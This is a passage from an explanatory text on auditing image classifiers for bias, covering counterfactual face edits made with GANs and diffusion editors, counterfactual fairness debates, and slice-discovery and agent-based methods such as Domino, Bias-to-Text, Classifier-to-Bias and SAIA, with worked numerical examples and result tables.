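*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues at Google, 2019) applies this idea to a classifier that detects whether a face is smiling. The researchers trained it on CelebA and chose smiling because it has harmless uses, such as helping a camera pick the best shot. The classifier's accuracy was 89.3%. The table breaks down its errors using CelebA's own labels.

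| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.3% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Heavy make-up | 90.2% | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy make-up | 88.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Lipstick | 90.3% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| No lipstick | 88.3% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Beard | 88.9% | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| No beard | 89.4% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Young | 90.0% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| Not young | 87.2% | 17.7% | 8.2% |
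| "Male" | 88.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Not "Male" | 90.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% |

The smile classifier is about equally accurate on faces with and without heavy make-up, but on made-up faces it wrongly predicts a smile more often and misses a real one less often. This pattern would appear if make-up raised the smile score, but it could have many other causes, because the people who wear heavy make-up in CelebA also differ from the rest in hair, sex and age.

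To separate these causes, Denton and colleagues edited faces in five steps:

1. They trained a generative adversarial network on CelebA. Its generator, G, turns a latent code *z* of 128 random numbers into a face, G(*z*).
2. They trained an encoder, a second network that works in the opposite direction and estimates the latent code of a given picture. For practice it had generated faces, whose codes the researchers already knew.
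3. They used the encoder to find codes for 800 CelebA photographs with an attribute, such as heavy make-up, and 800 without it. They then fitted a linear classifier to tell the two sets of codes apart.
4. They took the direction at right angles to that classifier's boundary and called it the attribute vector, *d*.
5. They moved random codes along *d*, generated the new faces and ran the smile detector on each face before and after.

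The linear classifier in step 3 computes *w*·*z* + *b*, where *w* is a list of 128 weights, and predicts "make-up" when the result is above zero. The attribute vector *d* is *w* divided by its length. A step along *d* raises the result more than any other step of the same size, so moving along *d* is the shortest way to add make-up and should disturb the rest of the face as little as possible. The researchers also balanced the two sets of photographs for smiling, so that moving along *d* would not add a smile as well.

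### Score changes and flipped decisions

Denton and colleagues define score sensitivity as

S = E[*f*(G(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(G(*z*))],

where *f* is the smile score, between 0 and 1, and E is the average over many random codes. Classification sensitivity is the same calculation with the decision, 1 for "smiling" and 0 for "not smiling", in place of the score. In this invented example, an edit adds make-up to five faces and the decision threshold is 0.5.

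| Face | Score before | Score after | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 | Stays "not smiling" |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | +0.09 | Flips to "smiling" |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.57 | +0.09 | Flips to "smiling" |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.06 | Flips to "not smiling" |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 | Stays "smiling" |

The changes add up to 0.20, so S is 0.20/5 = 0.04. Two decisions flip upwards and one downwards, so the classification sensitivity is (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2. Two of the three faces first classified as "not smiling" flip (67%), as does one of the two first classified as "smiling" (50%).

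Three of the five decisions changed, but the average score moved by only 0.04, partly because increases and decreases cancel out. An edit that raised half the scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1 would give an S of zero. The flips in each direction are therefore worth reporting, as is the average absolute change, which is 0.064 here.

In the real experiment, scores changed roughly in proportion to how far the code moved along the attribute vector, and the effects were larger for faces that started between 0.3 and 0.7. Edits to youth, heavy make-up, blond hair and stubble all changed some decisions, although the mouths looked nearly identical before and after. Denton and colleagues published the flip rates only as graphs, so it is clearer from the study that these edits matter than how much they matter.

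They also checked that the detector does not behave erratically on generated faces. They took pairs of faces it had labelled "smiling" and generated new faces from codes between those of each pair. The detector labelled 98% of the new faces "smiling" too.

A large S may mean that the detector responds to make-up, or that the edit changed something else, since the make-up direction sometimes also altered hair or removed a beard. Ranking attributes by S is also risky, because steps of equal length in latent space may not look equally large to a person.

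### Having people rate the edited faces

One remedy is to ask people what each edited image shows. For *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with other features held as constant as possible. Annotators rated every face for these attributes and for age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked. A face generated to look female counted as male if the annotators saw a man. The 520,000 ratings cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each, and took around ten hours.

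Changing several attributes independently also requires removing the overlap between their directions. Suppose the direction for hair length is (1, 0) and the direction for gender is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 along the hair direction then also moves the face 0.6 along the gender direction. Subtracting that part gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the gender direction. Moving along this new direction changes hair length without changing the linear estimate of gender, but the code has to move 25% further for the same change in hair. Before this correction, shortening the hair in Balakrishnan and colleagues' images also made faces look more masculine.

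The researchers trained two gender classifiers and tested them first on their own copy of the parliamentary photographs from *Gender Shades*. Both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. But on the matched synthetic faces, skin colour made no consistent difference. To allow for remaining differences between the faces, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of an error as a weighted sum of all the rated attributes. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant weights, but the weight for skin colour was negligible.

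They trace the disagreement to hair length. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so a classifier that makes more errors on short-haired women would appear to make more errors on darker-skinned ones. The group comparison suggests fixing this by collecting more photographs of darker-skinned women, whereas the experiment suggests collecting more of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour, and of children and teenagers.

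*Gender Shades* may still be right about commercial products despite this result, because Balakrishnan and colleagues, who all had positions at Amazon Web Services, tested only classifiers they had trained themselves. Their generator also tended to add earrings to darker-skinned women, which might have helped the classifiers and hidden an effect of skin colour. Even if short hair causes the errors rather than skin colour, darker-skinned women will still suffer more of them if they have short hair more often.

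The researchers found that the effect of gender depends on age, so the average effect will differ between a school and a retirement home. Their argument is therefore too strong when they say that the results of an experiment of this kind hold for any population because it measures a property of the classifier.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the method to face recognition. The researchers made Black, East Asian and White male and female versions of 100 starting faces, then varied pose, lighting, age and expression to produce 10,200 images. A synthetic face has no true identity, so nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person. For each pair, the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five.

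All three research models that Liang and colleagues tested had their lowest error rates on White faces. This is compatible with the earlier finding on skin colour, because they changed facial features as well as skin and tested a different task. They learned the directions for race and gender from images labelled by an existing classifier rather than by people, so the classifier's biases could have affected the edits. The earlier study avoided this weakness.

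### Edits that follow a causal graph

Some attributes affect others. Making someone forty years older would normally turn their hair grey, so an edit that leaves it brown may produce an unusual face instead of a fair comparison. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) address this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* by asking the auditor for a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from "young" to "grey hair" means that age affects hair colour.

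ImageCFGen follows Judea Pearl's three steps for counterfactual reasoning. In abduction, an encoder infers the latent code from the image *x* and its attributes *a*. In action, the auditor gives one attribute a new value. In prediction, the program updates the other attributes that this one affects, using equations estimated from data, and the generator draws the result. The edited image is G(E(*x*, *a*), *a_c*), where G is the generator, E is the encoder and *a_c* is the updated list of attributes. Reconstructions from the latent code are imperfect, so the researchers compare each edited image with an unedited reconstruction from the same code, not with the original photograph.

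One study used 10,000 photographs to test a classifier that labels CelebA faces "attractive". It defined bias as the share of all images whose label flipped to "attractive" minus the share whose label flipped the other way, and treated values above 0.05 as significant. As controls, it mirrored and brightened the pictures.

| Change | Labels that flipped | Flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
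| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |

Brightening the picture flipped more labels than any other change, but about equally in both directions. A classifier with a high flip rate may therefore be unstable without being biased. This control also suggests that pale skin did not raise scores merely by lightening the picture. Dash and colleagues say the classifier is also biased with respect to hair colour, but none of the three hair colours alone reached their threshold.

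The test detects an effect without showing where it came from. "Attractive" is an opinion, and the classifier may have learned a preference for pale skin from CelebA's annotators. The causal graph also made little difference in this experiment, because it has hair and skin colour not affecting each other. Where the graph's arrows do matter, two auditors who draw them differently will get different edits. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an accurate graph, and they describe the method as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

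### Editing photographs with words

Attribute vectors require labelled examples of every attribute and a generator for each kind of image. Text-guided diffusion models need neither and can edit ordinary photographs. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole test. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. The diffusion process then runs backwards to find the noise that would reproduce the photograph, and forwards again with the new caption. To preserve the layout, the program reuses the attention maps from the first run during part of the second. These maps record how the words relate to parts of the picture.

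The researchers used photographs from 15 ImageNet categories in which classifiers often rely on context. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Edited | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed on the unedited reconstructions, so passing a photograph through the diffusion model did not cause the errors. Changing the background affected the scores most. In one picture, replacing huskies with schnauzers was enough to make ResNet-50 miss a dog sled. But when 15 people checked the edited images, they found the original label still plausible for only 95% of them. Wrong labels could therefore explain up to about 5 points of each drop, which is more than ConvNeXt's entire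 drop of 4.2 points.

Image-editing models have since become much better at following instructions. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro Image to make ten versions of each of 48 real photographs of people in six occupations, changing only the facial signs of race and gender. The intended race and gender were visible in 97.9% of the 480 edited images.

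The researchers used these images to test five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not classifiers with fixed labels. Each model saw two versions of the same photograph and chose one, then saw them again in the opposite order. The researchers discarded the 19.2% of comparisons in which a model refused or changed its choice. The models tended to choose the man when asked who earned more, and the woman when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The direction of a bias can depend on the question, so a classifier needs testing on the labels it will give in use.

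A written instruction does not contain a causal graph, and according to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), a model that has only a prompt relies on correlations in its training data. The resulting unrequested changes can differ between groups. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that editors lightened the skin in 72–75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% of portraits of White people. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found more unrequested changes in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men.

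### Can an editor switch race or gender?

Behind many of these tests is an idea called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A classifier satisfies it if its output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For an image *x* of someone in group *a*, and any other group *a′*,

P(Ŷ = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(Ŷ_{A←*a′*} = *y* | *x*, *a*),

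where Ŷ is the classifier's output and A←*a′* means changing the group to *a′* along with everything that the group affects. The definition matches a common idea of discrimination, that someone would have got the job if they had been white.

Kohler-Hausmann and Moss both objected in 2019 that changing race as a single attribute rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. Denton and colleagues summarise the criticism as saying that race and gender cannot act as causes in this way. A person's race is bound up with how others treat them and with their family's history, so it cannot be changed while everything else about the person stays the same.

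It is hard to edit a photograph so that only the person's race or gender changes. Darkening the skin alone does not change the person's race, but changing the hair, features and clothes as well requires someone to decide what a Black person or a woman looks like, and the answer may be a stereotype.

Denton and colleagues respond by editing only observable features, such as beards and make-up, and not CelebA's "Male" attribute. CelebA treats gender as binary and visible, and its celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. A "Male" vector would therefore change several features that happen to occur together in these photographs, and publishing the results could suggest that men and women ought to look that way. Dash and colleagues left the attribute out for similar reasons.

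Balakrishnan and colleagues varied gender in synthetic faces. No real person is behind such a face, so "gender" here means only how a viewer would describe the picture. This is a reasonable basis for an audit, because the picture is also the classifier's only input. It supports the claim that a classifier reacts to features people read as female, which is narrower than a claim about what would happen to a man if he were a woman.

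Denton and colleagues' approach is safer still, but more limited. It can show that lipstick raises the smile score, but not whether women get more false positives as a result. That requires the table of error rates, for which the researchers did use the "Male" label.

### Passing the edit test with unequal error rates

A classifier can ignore a person's sex and still make unequal errors on men and women, as Jung, Yu and colleagues found in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024). They used InstructPix2Pix, a text-guided image editor from 2023, to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from the face datasets CelebA and LFW. Five annotators then checked whether features such as the jawline and facial hair had changed correctly and the rest of the face had stayed the same. Of the 720 CelebA edits, 230 passed. The annotators rejected 80% of the edits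 of men and 57% of the edits of women.

The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. The table shows how often the edit changed a prediction, and the larger of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Training method | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: changed by edit | CelebA: gap | LFW: accuracy | LFW: changed by edit | LFW: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
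| Standard | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Edited copies added to the training data | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 points | 90.3% | 12.2% | 7.9 points |
| Penalty for scoring a photo and its edited copy differently | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

The penalty cut the changed predictions by three-quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but the gap in error rates widened on both.

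Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that correlate with sex but that the edit doesn't change, such as hair length. Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair in 95% of long-haired blond people and 45% of short-haired ones, and ignores the face. If 80% of the blond women and 10% of the blond men have long hair, it recognises blond hair in 85% of the blond women (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45%) and 50% of the blond men (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45%). The gap is 35 points, but editing the jawline and beard would not change any predictions.

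Their theorem puts a limit on this gap. For a counterfactually fair classifier and people whose true label is *y*,

|P(Ŷ = *y′* | A = 0, *y*) − P(Ŷ = *y′* | A = 1, *y*)| ≤ Σ P(*x_Y* | *y*) × max |P(Ŷ = *y′* | *x_Y*, *x_G*) − P(Ŷ = *y′* | *x_Y*, *x_G′*)|.

Here A is the person's sex, *x_Y* is the part of the image that shows the label, such as hair colour, and *x_G* and *x_G′* are two versions of the part that shows the correlated feature, such as long and short hair. The sum runs over the possible values of *x_Y*. The right-hand side is the largest change in the prediction that hair length alone could cause, averaged over people with that label. This limit is 50 points in the example. If the classifier ignores hair length, the limit is zero and the error rates must be equal. A high limit allows the error rates to differ but does not prove that they do.

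To test the explanation, the researchers edited hair length in CelebA photographs. The edits changed 15.3% of the standard classifier's predictions and 20.4% of the predictions from the classifier trained with the penalty. Training a classifier to ignore the face had apparently made it rely more on the hair. The researchers' own method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, trains a new classifier to imitate the standard one's average response to each photograph and its edited copy. The edits changed 10.9% of this classifier's predictions, and it had the smallest gaps in error rates.

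The theorem assumes that sex does not cause hair length. Someone who thinks that social norms about gender affect hair length would want the edit to change the hair too, and the classifier in the example would then fail the test. Whether a classifier passes can therefore depend on what the auditor counts as part of gender.

The samples are also small. On CelebA, 10.3% of 230 pairs is about 24 pairs, and 2.5% is about six. The researchers used the same editor for training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from classifiers learning to ignore traces that this editor leaves.

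Equal error rates do not guarantee a pass on the edit test either, so an audit needs both tests. Jung and colleagues tried five training methods designed to equalise errors between groups. On CelebA, the methods reduced the share of changed predictions from 10.3% to between 4.6% and 9.1%. On LFW, however, the share stayed between 15.8% and 18.7%, close to the standard classifier's 18.1%.

### Other ways to pass without being fair

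A classifier that labels every face "smiling" passes any edit test, because its label never changes. This is why Jung and colleagues considered only models with at least 98% of the standard classifier's accuracy. A useful classifier can also pass because few test faces scored near the threshold. Moving the threshold after the audit could then cause label flips that the auditor never saw.

Sometimes the edit fails to change the attribute. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attempt to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA. With an older method, the beard classifier detected a beard in 74.8% of cases, though the beards looked pasted on. With the newer method, it detected one in only 1.3%, because the method preserved the original face. An auditor who used the newer method to test a smile detector would compare almost identical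 pictures and could mistake the detector's unchanged output for fairness. Before recording a pass, the auditor should have people confirm that the attribute changed.

Testing one attribute at a time can also miss effects that appear only when attributes are combined, as with the minivans mistaken for snowplows. Balakrishnan and colleagues' sets of eight faces can reveal such effects for three attributes, but each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of faces in a set, so ten attributes would need 1,024 versions of every face.

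## Finding biases that no one has listed

Most of the tests described so far can find a bias only if the auditor thinks to test for it, and the worst failure may involve something nobody listed. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes X-ray classifiers that detect collapsed lungs partly by looking for a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

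Researchers have tried to find biases that no one has listed by grouping a classifier's mistakes on labelled images, by having a language model propose biases and then collecting images to test for those biases, and by letting a language model run its own experiments.

### Grouping similar mistakes

A slice discovery method takes a classifier and a set of labelled images, and returns subgroups of images, or "slices", that the classifier often gets wrong. The images in each slice should also have something recognisable in common, because a list of the worst mistakes tends to mix unrelated images.

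For *The Spotlight* (2021), d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues searched the classifier's final hidden layer, the last list of numbers that the network computes before its scores. Images that the network treats as similar have similar numbers there. The method shines a "spotlight" on one region of this space, giving image *i* the weight

*k_i* = max(1 − τ‖*x_i* − μ‖², 0),

where *x_i* is the image's list of numbers, μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ controls how narrow it is. The program adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. So that the spotlight can't shrink onto a few bad images, the weights must add up to at least a set share of the dataset, which is 2% for images. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this is a total weight of 1,000. The program then discounts the losses it has already found and searches again. Each search took less than a minute on one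 graphics processor.

The researchers tried this on a ResNet-18 that classifies gender in FairFace photographs. The first five spotlights showed faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program had no labels for these properties, and FairFace doesn't record pose or lighting. However, the researchers judged the groups by eye and did not measure how often the method finds a known bias. They describe the results on chest X-rays as more ambiguous.

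Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced a year later, has three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space, turns each image into a list of numbers, or embedding.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the images into clusters by their embeddings, correct labels and predicted labels.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

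In the second step, the probability that an image belongs to a cluster is proportional to

P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × [P(label | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster)]^γ,

where γ sets how much the mistakes count relative to the image's appearance. Suppose the classifier calls a waterbird a landbird. In cluster 1, 90% of the images show waterbirds and the classifier predicts "landbird" for 90%, so the term in square brackets is 0.81. In cluster 2, 90% show waterbirds but the classifier predicts "landbird" for only 5%, so the term is 0.045, which is 18 times smaller. Suppose also that the clusters are equally large and the image's appearance fits cluster 2 a hundred times better. With γ at 1, the image goes to cluster 2, with the pictures it resembles. With γ at 2, the factor of 18 becomes 324, and the image joins the other mistakes in cluster 1.

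To measure how often such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they made a known subgroup rare in the training data, linked it to the label by a spurious correlation, or gave it wrong labels. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of the cases, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault.

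Domino's advantage depended on the type of fault. For spurious correlations in photographs, a simple baseline that sorts images by correct and predicted label beat Domino's clustering step. Representations from the classifier's own hidden layer were much worse than CLIP's for finding rare or mislabelled subgroups, but nearly as good for finding spurious correlations. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies on a spurious cue, such as the background, has to represent that cue internally.

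A phrase that fits the pictures in a cluster may not describe what caused the errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to address this problem by grouping the mistakes of a concept bottleneck model, which first scores named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, and then predicts the label from those scores. The explanation therefore uses quantities that the prediction depends on, but most classifiers that people download are not concept bottleneck models.

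### Turning mistakes into keywords

Domino can only choose from phrases that someone has supplied. Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2024) present in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, takes its words from the pictures instead. It collects the images of one class that the classifier got wrong, has a captioning model describe each one, and extracts the words that keep recurring. It then scores each keyword *a* as

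score(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong images) − sim(*a*, correct images),

where sim is the average similarity that CLIP gives between the word and the images. For waterbirds that a classifier had mistaken for landbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "species" scored −0.09 and "bird" −0.17. The subtraction removes words that fit every picture in the class.

The method recovered the known biases in several standard datasets. For example, it produced the keyword "man" for blond people whose hair colour the classifier got wrong. It also suggested new biases. On household objects from countries with different incomes, the keywords included "cave" for wardrobes in dark rooms, "fire" for traditional stoves and "hole" for squat toilets. On ImageNet, CLIP tended to label ants as bees when the ants were on flowers.

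A keyword can also point to a fault in the test set. "Bee" was a keyword for ImageNet's "fly" class because some of the pictures labelled "fly" showed bees. The keywords also depend on the captioning model. All five models that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "lake". The researchers warn that captioning models may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

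Kim and colleagues don't report what share of a classifier's biases Bias-to-Text finds overall, but Guimard and colleagues measured this for a recent face classifier while testing a rival method. They used CelebA's 40 attributes to work out which biases the classifier had, and Bias-to-Text correctly identified 4.5% of them.

### Adding reports and scanner records

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use hospitals' written reports and technical records as well as their images. A medical version of CLIP embeds the X-ray, the report and the scanner's record, and the program joins the embeddings and clusters them as before. It then looks for words that are more common in the reports and records of a high-error cluster than in those of correctly classified images of the same class.

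The researchers planted three faults in classifiers trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. In the collapsed-lung classifier's training images, healthy lungs usually appeared with tubes or other devices. For the enlarged-heart classifier, very few of the sick patients' training images were side views. For the third, 30% of the abnormal front views were mislabeled. They ran each test 100 times, with affected images making up 20% of the test set. The table shows the percentage of the ten images most typical of a cluster that belonged to the affected group. The baseline is that group's share of all the classifier's mistakes, without clustering.

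| Information used | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 56.7% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Report | 57.8% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
| Scanner record | 53.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Image and record | 63.8% | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| Report and record | 55.1% | 85.2% | 74.4% |
| All three | 56.8% | 74.2% | 51.3% |
| Baseline | 47.2% | 30.1% | 67.2% |

More information did not always help. The scanner record did best on side views because it already states the direction of the view. With wrong labels, using all three sources was worse than not clustering. Even the good results somewhat overstate what an auditor could expect, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five clusters in each run, and an auditor who doesn't already know the bias can't tell which cluster is best.

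The words were still often useful. Those for the devices included "tube" and "line". The distinctive word for the wrong labels was "portable", which helps only a reader who knows that portable machines take front views.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A group of pictures is useful only if someone can work out what is wrong with them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. The researchers planted no errors, so the students were looking for the network's natural weaknesses.

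Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis about each group, for example that the network misses broccoli on pizza. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of mistakes. The researchers then found other photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

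| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random mistakes could easily be due to chance. These percentages cover only the 136 of 180 hypotheses for which the researchers found at least 15 matching photographs.

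Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the photographs in a group supported them. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods deliberately pick out mistakes. Suppose a network finds the skis in 70% of all skiing photographs, and also in 70% of those taken among trees. If there are 500 skiing photographs with trees, the network misses the skis in 150 of them, and a group of 20 of those would look like strong evidence of a problem with trees.

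People also interpret the same pictures differently. Three students saw each group, and for the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave the same explanation only 25% of the time and three different ones 30% of the time. An auditor should therefore have several people suggest explanations, then test each on new images that fit the description, including images the classifier gets right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for counterexamples, which would also make people less likely to become attached to a first guess.

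### Starting without labelled images

Someone who downloads a classifier may have no labelled images to run these methods on. Classifier-to-Bias, the method that Guimard and colleagues developed, needs only the classifier and a written description of its task:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes attributes that might matter for each label, and possible values for each. For minibuses, one attribute is lighting, with values such as day and night.
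2. The language model writes a caption for each combination of label and value.
3. A retrieval system finds 20 images for each caption, either with the search engine Bing or by using CLIP to search a collection of 12 million web images.
4. The program runs the classifier on these images, treating the caption as the correct answer.

The bias score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on that value minus its average accuracy on the other values of the same attribute. Suppose the accuracy on minibuses is 90% by day, 88% at dusk and 65% at night. The score for night is 65 − (90 + 88)/2 = −24. The score for day is 90 − (88 + 65)/2 = +13.5, and for dusk it is 88 − (90 + 65)/2 = +10.5. Dusk has a positive score even though the classifier is slightly less accurate at dusk than by day, because a very low accuracy on one value raises the scores of all the others. The accuracies are therefore worth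 reporting too.

Twenty images is also a very small sample. An accuracy of 65% on 20 images has a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 82%. A single mistake changes the accuracy by 5 points, which is the threshold at which Guimard and colleagues count a gap as a bias.

They tested the method on CelebA and on ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet validation set with labels for 16 factors such as pose and lighting. The table shows the share of known biases that each method found in the right direction, found in the wrong direction, or missed. A method gets the direction wrong if, for example, it reports that a classifier does better on young people when it actually does worse.

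| Classifier and method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, FaceXFormer: Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| CelebA, FaceXFormer: Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| CelebA, FaceXFormer: Classifier-to-Bias, image collection | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50: Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50: Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
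| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50: Classifier-to-Bias, image collection | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

Classifier-to-Bias found more of the known biases than Bias-to-Text, even though Bias-to-Text had labelled images. But on ImageNet-X, Classifier-to-Bias got the direction of the biases it found right only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The pattern was similar for the other three ImageNet classifiers. On this evidence, the method is useful for suggesting what to test but not for deciding which group is worse off.

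Guimard and colleagues blame the wrong directions partly on retrieval. When they had CLIP search CelebA for combinations of attributes, only a little over 40% of its best matches were right. The high share of missed biases is harder to interpret. A bias counts as found only if the program's wording is very close to the dataset's, so the program may have found some of the "missed" biases under another name. Real biases outside the datasets' labels, such as the vision transformer's apparent trouble with spherical birdhouses, also don't count.

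*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models without needing even a defined task. On FairFace photographs, it found that one model linked smiling with the phrase "good person", and that AIM-V2 was more likely to retrieve Asian people and smiling people for the query "person". Of 15 associations that could be checked on a second face dataset, 14 ran in the same direction. Repeating the check on a second dataset is a useful test for any discovery method, because a quirk of one image collection is unlikely to reappear in another.

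### An agent that runs its own experiments

Classifier-to-Bias proposes its list only once, while SAIA, the agent described earlier, revises its ideas as results come in. SAIA starts with what the highest-scoring real photographs for a label have in common, and it writes short programs to run its tests. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Li and colleagues built each of their 130 test models by combining two networks. One is an object detector that scores the image for an object, such as a bench, and the other checks for the planted attribute, such as a beach. If the attribute is missing, the model lowers the bench score. The models cover 18 kinds of dependency, including colour, material, setting, age and gender.

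To grade a conclusion, the researchers generated ten images that should score high if it was right and ten that should score low, then counted how many scored as predicted. The average grade rose steadily over ten rounds and approached the grade for the true description. The gain over other methods was moderate. For strongly biased models, GPT-4 judged SAIA's conclusions closer to the truth than those of simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

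SAIA succeeded on 80% of the models that needed both of two planted attributes and 20% of those for which either was enough, but each rate rests on only five models. In three of its four failures on the either-or models, it identified neither attribute. Li and colleagues favour the explanation that SAIA stopped too soon, which can account for finding one attribute and missing the other, but not for these three failures. For a detector that responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that the detector responded more strongly to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found something correlated with the cause.

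Nobody knows which attributes CLIP and YOLOv8 actually rely on, so the researchers also checked SAIA's conclusions on real photographs. The table gives the average score with and without the attribute SAIA identified. The CLIP scores measure similarity to a phrase and vary within a narrow range, so they aren't comparable with YOLOv8's.

| Model and label | Generated: with | Generated: without | Real: with | Real: without |
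|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences were in the expected direction, but their sizes changed a lot. The gap for wine glasses almost disappeared, while the gap for pedestrians with and without a crosswalk doubled. The crosswalk may not account for all of that larger gap, because real photographs without a crosswalk may differ in other ways, such as showing people further away.

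### What a language model doesn't think to test

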